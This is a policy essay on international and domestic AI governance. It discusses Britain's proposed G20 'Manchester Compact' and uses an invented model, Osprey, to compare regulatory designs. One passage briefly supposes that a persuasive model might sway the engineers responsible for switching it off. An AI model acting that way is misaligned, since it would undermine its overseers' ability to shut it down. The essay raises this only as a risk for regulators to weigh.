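Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, for 2027. In September 2026 Andy Burnham said he would use it to negotiate a global AI agreement, presenting Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). By the end of November he had named the agreement the Manchester Compact and described its four guardrails to senior MPs. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government was putting this agreement ahead of a domestic AI law.

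The plan begins with technical standards. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami, where the United States hands over the presidency. In Byrne's published transcript, Burnham suggested to MPs that independent experts might work inside the AI laboratories. Leaders would then sign the compact at the G20 summit in Manchester, which is scheduled for 27 and 28 November 2027 (Cabinet Office, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*, 2026).

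The compact is mainly about catastrophe, and only its fourth guardrail, that AI should be a force for good, is broad enough to cover social change. It would join the two concerns only at the level of strategy, if at all. It would presumably be a political commitment, as G20 declarations usually are. Governments that wanted more could add protocols on other subjects later.

The G20's membership suits this purpose fairly well. It includes the United States, China, the EU and the African Union, so an agreement among its members would cover nearly every country where companies train frontier models, and it would not need the consent of all UN members. The G20 leaves out some places with large data centres, such as the United Arab Emirates, but they could sign the agreement later.

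The United States and China are the two most important members and the hardest to persuade. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can lead on preventing loss of control but needs both countries. ABC News (2026), in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, reports that Trump has dismissed international guardrails, writing in September that the only control AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. In terms of the earlier example, State A may not value safety limits at 5.

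American policy is less hostile than that remark suggests, though. The White House has asked six companies to hire outside auditors, which is close to Burnham's third guardrail, and the United States signed the undemanding New Delhi declaration. The United States might accept a compact that let it count its own arrangements as compliance, but the compact might then require no more than companies already do.

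Burnham could go ahead without the reluctant powers. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, calls this a "coalition of the willing" and describes disagreements within Burnham's government and a very tight timetable. By the UN panel's figures, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. That leaves only 10% for a coalition without them. Its members could still set conditions for selling models in their markets, and these would matter more if the EU took part. But they could not stop a dangerous training run in the United States or China.

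Burnham's precedent is Gordon Brown, who used Britain's last G20 presidency to strengthen financial regulation after the crash of 2008, when his colleagues had just watched banks fail. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) write in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that rapid progress on AI governance may also become politically possible only in a crisis, when doing nothing becomes too harmful. In the example, if an AI-assisted outbreak made safety limits worth 3 to State B instead of −2, both states would accept them without any exchange. But frightened governments might also write rules for the disaster they had just seen and overlook the next one. Britain therefore has a reason to prepare a text in 2027, even if the larger powers refuse to sign it then.

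In the meantime, Britain can offer countries without frontier developers help with testing models. Burnham has promised to open the AI Security Institute's expertise to other governments, and the UN panel found that most countries can't assess the most capable models themselves. A government that signed the compact could get help testing a model in its own languages before its hospitals bought it. This would be issue linkage on a small scale, and it would cost Britain little. If India or Brazil also asked for large amounts of computing power, Britain would have to get most of it from the United States.

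## Arrangements that join the two only in part

A treaty on catastrophic risk would join the two concerns without merging them if it let governments add protocols on other subjects later. Legislators can also pass one rule that people support for different reasons, let several regulators share a reporting system, or put a small office above the regulators to coordinate them.

An invented case makes these options easier to compare. Purely as an illustration, suppose that a company in Varland has trained a model called Osprey, and that its tests before release produce three findings:

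- People with no scientific training plan the production of a dangerous pathogen far better with Osprey's help than with a search engine.
- In conversations about a pension reform, Osprey changes the minds of 12% of volunteers, compared with 4% for professional campaigners.
- Osprey correctly processes 94% of insurance claims. About 60,000 people in Varland do this work for a living.

The first finding points to catastrophic technical failure and the third to societal transformation. The second, on persuasion, could point to either, because a persuasive model might sway voters or the engineers responsible for switching it off.

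### One rule, different reasons

Some members of Varland's parliament want to limit Osprey's powers of persuasion because they fear losing control of later models. Others want the same limit to stop rich parties from buying elections. Both groups can vote for it without agreeing on which fear is better founded.

Such a deal is an incompletely theorised agreement. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, used the idea to explain how judges who disagree about basic values can still decide cases together. They agree on the result and a modest reason for it, without trying to agree on deeper reasons. People also support endangered species laws for different reasons. Some feel a duty to nature, some value stable ecosystems, and others hope that an obscure species will yield a medicine. The seven members of the US Sentencing Commission disagreed about how much punishment each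 crime deserved and had no data precise enough to base sentences on deterrence, so they based their guidelines mainly on average past sentences.

These agreements save time and make defeat easier to bear, because the losers lose one decision without having their whole outlook rejected. But Sunstein was thinking mainly of judges. Legislators have a democratic mandate to argue about first principles, so they have less reason to avoid those arguments.

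Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recommend the idea to people who disagree about whether to focus on near-term or long-term AI problems. They think it suits cases where the underlying disagreement looks impossible to resolve and a shared practical problem is urgent. They suggest four subjects: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, military AI, AI-generated disinformation, and opaque tools that shape what people see and believe. People focused on the near term might object to such tools because of commercial surveillance today, while those focused on the long term might fear that a future generation could use them to impose its values permanently. Their best precedent is a group of technical and social scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s. The group stayed united on concrete goals, and Stix and Maas credit it with helping to bring about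 the 1972 treaty that limited those defences.

Osprey's persuasion fits this list well, and its help with pathogens overlaps with the first subject. The claims clerks are harder to fit in, because someone who worries only about pandemics has no obvious reason to support retraining them, except perhaps in exchange for a vote on something else.

The agreement on persuasion may also fail once a decision depends on the reasons behind it. Sunstein describes a court that had to decide whether a ban on selling babies also prohibited paying a surrogate mother. The majority saw plausible differences between the two, while the dissenters thought surrogacy posed the same dangers. Each side needed some account of what the ban was for, though not a grand theory of the family.

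Suppose Varland's health ministry wants to use Osprey to persuade parents to vaccinate their children. Coalition members who feared loss of control may not mind, because officials choose the message and can stop the campaign. Those who feared for democracy may think the government is the last body that should have such a tool. Sunstein says courts should not extend a ban to a plausibly different case until the legislature has considered it. The question would then return to parliament, where the coalition that passed the rule would split.

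Stix and Maas warn that the parties to such an agreement may not know in advance which future questions will break it. They also call the agreement a stopgap, because settling quickly on one policy could end a discussion that would have led both sides to prefer another. A careless agreement may amount to no more than a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which is too vague to guide action.

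They propose keeping the agreement close to specific actions. In Varland, a duty to run a standard persuasion test and send the results to the electoral commission would probably survive the vaccination dispute. Both groups want to know how persuasive Osprey is, even if they would use the results differently.

A series of such deals may still leave a country with inconsistent laws. Varland could restrict a chatbot that changes 12% of minds while ignoring a news feed that changes 15%. Sunstein considers a similar objection, based on the work of the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, that reasoning from case to case makes law consistent only in some areas. He replies that many judges deciding many cases could not achieve full consistency anyway. That reply applies less well to a parliament writing a single statute.

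### A general treaty with separate protocols

Osprey will also be on sale abroad, so other governments will have an interest in its release. They could sign a framework convention, a treaty that sets out general aims and duties and lets the parties add detailed agreements, called protocols, later. The convention would cover both catastrophic risk and social change under one strategy, while each protocol could have its own duties and thresholds.

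*Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) distinguishes agreements on abstract phrases, which help people write constitutions, from agreements on particular practices. A framework convention begins with agreement on abstract phrases and relies on its protocols for agreement on particular practices.

The best-known success concerns the ozone layer. The *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985) required countries to take "appropriate measures" against damage to the layer, but set no limit on any chemical. Countries had to cooperate on research and share information. They had to control an activity only if it turned out that it caused harm, or was likely to, by damaging the ozone layer. The convention also created a regular conference of its members, which reviews the science and can adopt a protocol if all members have had the draft for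 six months.

Countries then agreed on the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), which took effect in January 1989 and limited particular chemicals. Its members can tighten these limits without negotiating a new treaty. An "adjustment" to the cuts for chemicals already listed binds every member, while an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it, as the *Montreal Protocol Handbook* explains. By 2011 the protocol's 197 members had together cut their use of ozone-depleting substances by about 98%, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Success in the making* (2012).

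Some framework conventions have taken much longer than others to produce later agreements. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) compares the dates on which conventions and their later agreements took effect. The gap was four months for ozone. For climate change, it was 11 years to the Kyoto Protocol and 22 to the Paris Agreement, and for biodiversity it was 10 years to the first protocol and 21 to the second. Governments often choose a framework because they cannot agree on details, and signing it does not remove the disagreement.

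*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to a clear scientific consensus, identifiable alternative technologies and financial help for poorer countries. It adds that AI develops faster, involves more kinds of actors and has more immediate competitive implications.

Osprey's three findings meet these conditions to different degrees. A version of Osprey that refuses to help with pathogens would be a fair substitute for the original, much as a safer coolant can replace a harmful one. A model that replaces claims clerks has no such substitute, because replacing clerks is what insurers are paying for. Officials can measure a chemical in tonnes, but Osprey's abilities are harder to measure because they may change when a customer connects it to new tools. The ozone treaties are good evidence that countries can add detail to a general promise. However, they covered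 many substances that all caused one kind of harm, so they give little support for putting pandemics and employment in the same treaty.

Villalobos and Maas nevertheless favour a broad convention on AI, partly because separate treaties could divide the world into rival groups with conflicting rules. Their convention would set exact duties where governments already agree and general ones elsewhere. It would also list the protocols that governments must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and begin checking compliance at once. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, proposes a similar convention. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), the proposal lists nine possible protocols on sharing AI's benefits, reducing global risks and making legitimate decisions.

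Under the hybrid, governments could agree immediately to block a model like Osprey until it stopped helping novices with pathogens. They might agree on an elections protocol three years later, and might never agree on one for work. This would be better than delaying the pathogen rule until they had agreed on the other two. But Osprey's successors could influence several elections before the elections protocol took effect.

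With separate protocols, a country could also ratify only the ones it likes, which would undo any bargain based on issue linkage. Villalobos and Maas suggest making access to markets and to some of AI's benefits depend on compliance. That might work on a country that wants to buy Osprey, but it gives other countries little leverage over the one where Osprey's developer is based.

The Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights is titled a framework convention, but adding such protocols to it would be awkward. States that are not already eligible can join only if every member agrees, and Villalobos and Maas think most of its obligations repeat existing international rules. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the treaty's exemptions to limit its effect.

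### Instruments that several regulators can share

Within one country, regulators can keep separate duties and still use the same information. Parliament would set out the reporting system in a single law, and each regulator would enforce its own rules.

Incident reporting is the simplest case. Suppose that after its release Osprey gives someone part of a recipe for a toxin, helps a political party send misleading messages to pensioners, and wrongly refuses 9,000 claims for an insurer. The developer could report all three incidents on one form, and an official could pass them to the safety institute, the electoral commission and the ombudsman respectively. Deadlines could still differ, as they do under the EU's Code of Practice. The World Internet Conference's 2025 report describes a more ambitious version, in which companies and research institutions would share standardised risk assessments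 throughout a model's development to provide early warning.

The main weakness is that much social change, such as a hiring freeze, never produces an incident to report. Varland would also need regular figures on use, such as how many insurers run Osprey and what share of claims it handles without a person.

Secrecy is another difficulty. The labour inspectorate doesn't need to know how Osprey helped with a pathogen, and each extra reader makes a leak more likely. The ozone convention requires a body that receives confidential information to protect it, and to combine it with other information before passing it on to all the members. Varland's reporting office could likewise send the inspectorate industry totals and keep the biological details within the safety institute.

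Developers may also report problems less candidly if one admission can bring fines from three agencies. Parliament could promise not to punish a company for a problem that it reports promptly, as long as the company remained responsible for any harm the problem caused.

Regulators can also share access to models. The safety institute might test Osprey's abilities in biology on the same secure computers that the electoral commission's researchers use to test how well it persuades people. This would save money and leave fewer copies of the model to steal. The labour inspectorate could use the computers to learn which clerical tasks Osprey does well, but it would still have to ask insurers how many clerks they intended to keep.

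Whistleblower protection can cover both concerns because an employee often doesn't know which law a company has broken. An engineer who learns that managers have hidden the persuasion results should be able to tell one office, which would find the right regulator. The law should protect people who report serious dangers even when no law has been broken, which GAAIA did not. It should also cover customers' staff, since an insurer's employees will notice wrongly refused claims long before Osprey's developer does.

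### A coordinator above the regulators

Someone still has to read these reports and decide who should act. The World Internet Conference's report describes a similar problem at the United Nations, where UNESCO works on AI ethics, the International Telecommunication Union on technical standards and the Human Rights Council on privacy. The report proposes a coordinating mechanism with a common agenda. It also suggests that experts should handle routine risks, specialised organisations should handle those in their own fields, and senior leaders should discuss the most serious.

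If Varland did the same, ministers would hear about the pathogen finding that afternoon, while the forecast about claims clerks would go to a junior official. That is sensible on the first day. But a slow change might stay with the junior official for years, because no single month's figures look alarming. The coordinator could prevent this by deciding in advance when the matter must go to ministers, for example once insurers have cut 5,000 posts.

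If a coordinator can only hold meetings, busy agencies will send someone junior and change nothing. But if it can overrule them all, it takes on all their conflicting goals, as Biber warned. A middle course would let it assign each finding to an agency within ten days, demand a written answer and publish a list of findings that no agency has the power to handle. The five approaches that the British Commons committee called "interlocking" would probably need an office like this to connect them.

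A coordinator on its own joins the two concerns only at the level of strategy. Its advantage over a written strategy is its staff, who can notice gaps in the strategy.

### Osprey under three designs

In the first design, one agency holds all the powers in Varland's two acts, has a general power to deal with other serious harms from AI, and decides whether Osprey can go on sale. The second is Varland's two existing acts without the national strategy or any exchange of information between the enforcers. The third has one strategy, a shared reporting system and a coordinator, while the safety institute, the electoral commission and the labour inspectorate each have their own duties. Parliament has given the electoral commission power to restrict AI in campaigns.

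| Design | Finding | Who must act | Evidence | Before or after release? | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single regulator | Pathogen | The agency and the developer | Tests with novices | Before | Dangers that nobody tested for |
| Single regulator | Persuasion | The agency and the developer | Trials with volunteers, then use in campaigns | Both | Its own mistakes or bias about political speech |
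| Single regulator | Clerical work | The agency and insurers | Task tests, then notices from insurers | Mostly after | Slow changes, if urgent work takes its staff |
| Two unconnected regulators | Pathogen | The safety institute and the developer | Tests with novices | Before | Side effects of its remedy on elections and work |
| Two unconnected regulators | Persuasion | Nobody | None required | Neither | The whole finding |
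| Two unconnected regulators | Clerical work | Insurers and the labour inspectorate | Notices from insurers | After | The early warning in the developer's tests |
| Shared reporting, separate duties | Pathogen | The safety institute and the developer | Tests with novices | Before | Dangers that nobody tested for |
| Shared reporting, separate duties | Persuasion | The electoral commission, developer and campaigns | Trials with volunteers, then use in campaigns | Both | Campaigns that secretly use other models |
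| Shared reporting, separate duties | Clerical work | The labour inspectorate and insurers | Task tests, figures on use and notices | Planning before, duties after | How much of a fall in hiring is due to Osprey |

All three designs handle the pathogen finding much the same way, because the evidence is available before release and the developer can act on it. They start to differ over the remedy. Suppose the developer offers to sell Osprey only to businesses that pass a security check. The check would keep Osprey from most people who might misuse its biological knowledge, but insurers and campaign consultancies would pass easily.

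With two unconnected regulators, the safety institute would have no reason to object. The election campaign would begin with a few consultancies owning the most persuasive tool in the country, and the labour inspectorate would not hear of Osprey until the first insurer gave notice of dismissals. Parliament could close this gap by adding persuasion to the institute's remit, but the next unforeseen finding might fall into another gap.

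A single agency would have the advantage of seeing all three findings together, and it could ban campaign use as a condition of sale. But people would also bring every dispute about Osprey into the decision on whether to release it. Unions would press the agency to block Osprey over jobs that insurers might or might not cut, and the governing party might press it to restrict only the opposition's campaigns. After release, the agency would tend to neglect the clerks if parliament judged it by its tests, as the multitask model predicts.

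If the bodies shared reporting but kept separate duties, the coordinator would send the proposed sales rule to the other two bodies for comment. The electoral commission could ban Osprey from campaigns under its own law. The labour inspectorate could warn insurers of their duties and help plan retraining several months before the first dismissals. It should spend cautiously at that stage, since insurers might keep their clerks and settle claims faster instead.

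The report alone would not have protected the election. If parliament had given the commission the persuasion results but no power over campaigns, the commission could only have published a warning. The third design would not fully protect the clerks either. An insurer that leaves 400 posts empty as people retire could argue that it has replaced nobody and so owes no notice or retraining. The figures on use would show what was happening, but parliament would have to change the duty to cover it.

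Coordination also takes time, and when three agencies share the work, each can blame the others for a mistake. Parliament could name the body responsible for each finding and let the safety institute act in an emergency without waiting for comments. If Osprey were already on sale when the institute discovered the pathogen problem, the institute would need to suspend the model that day.
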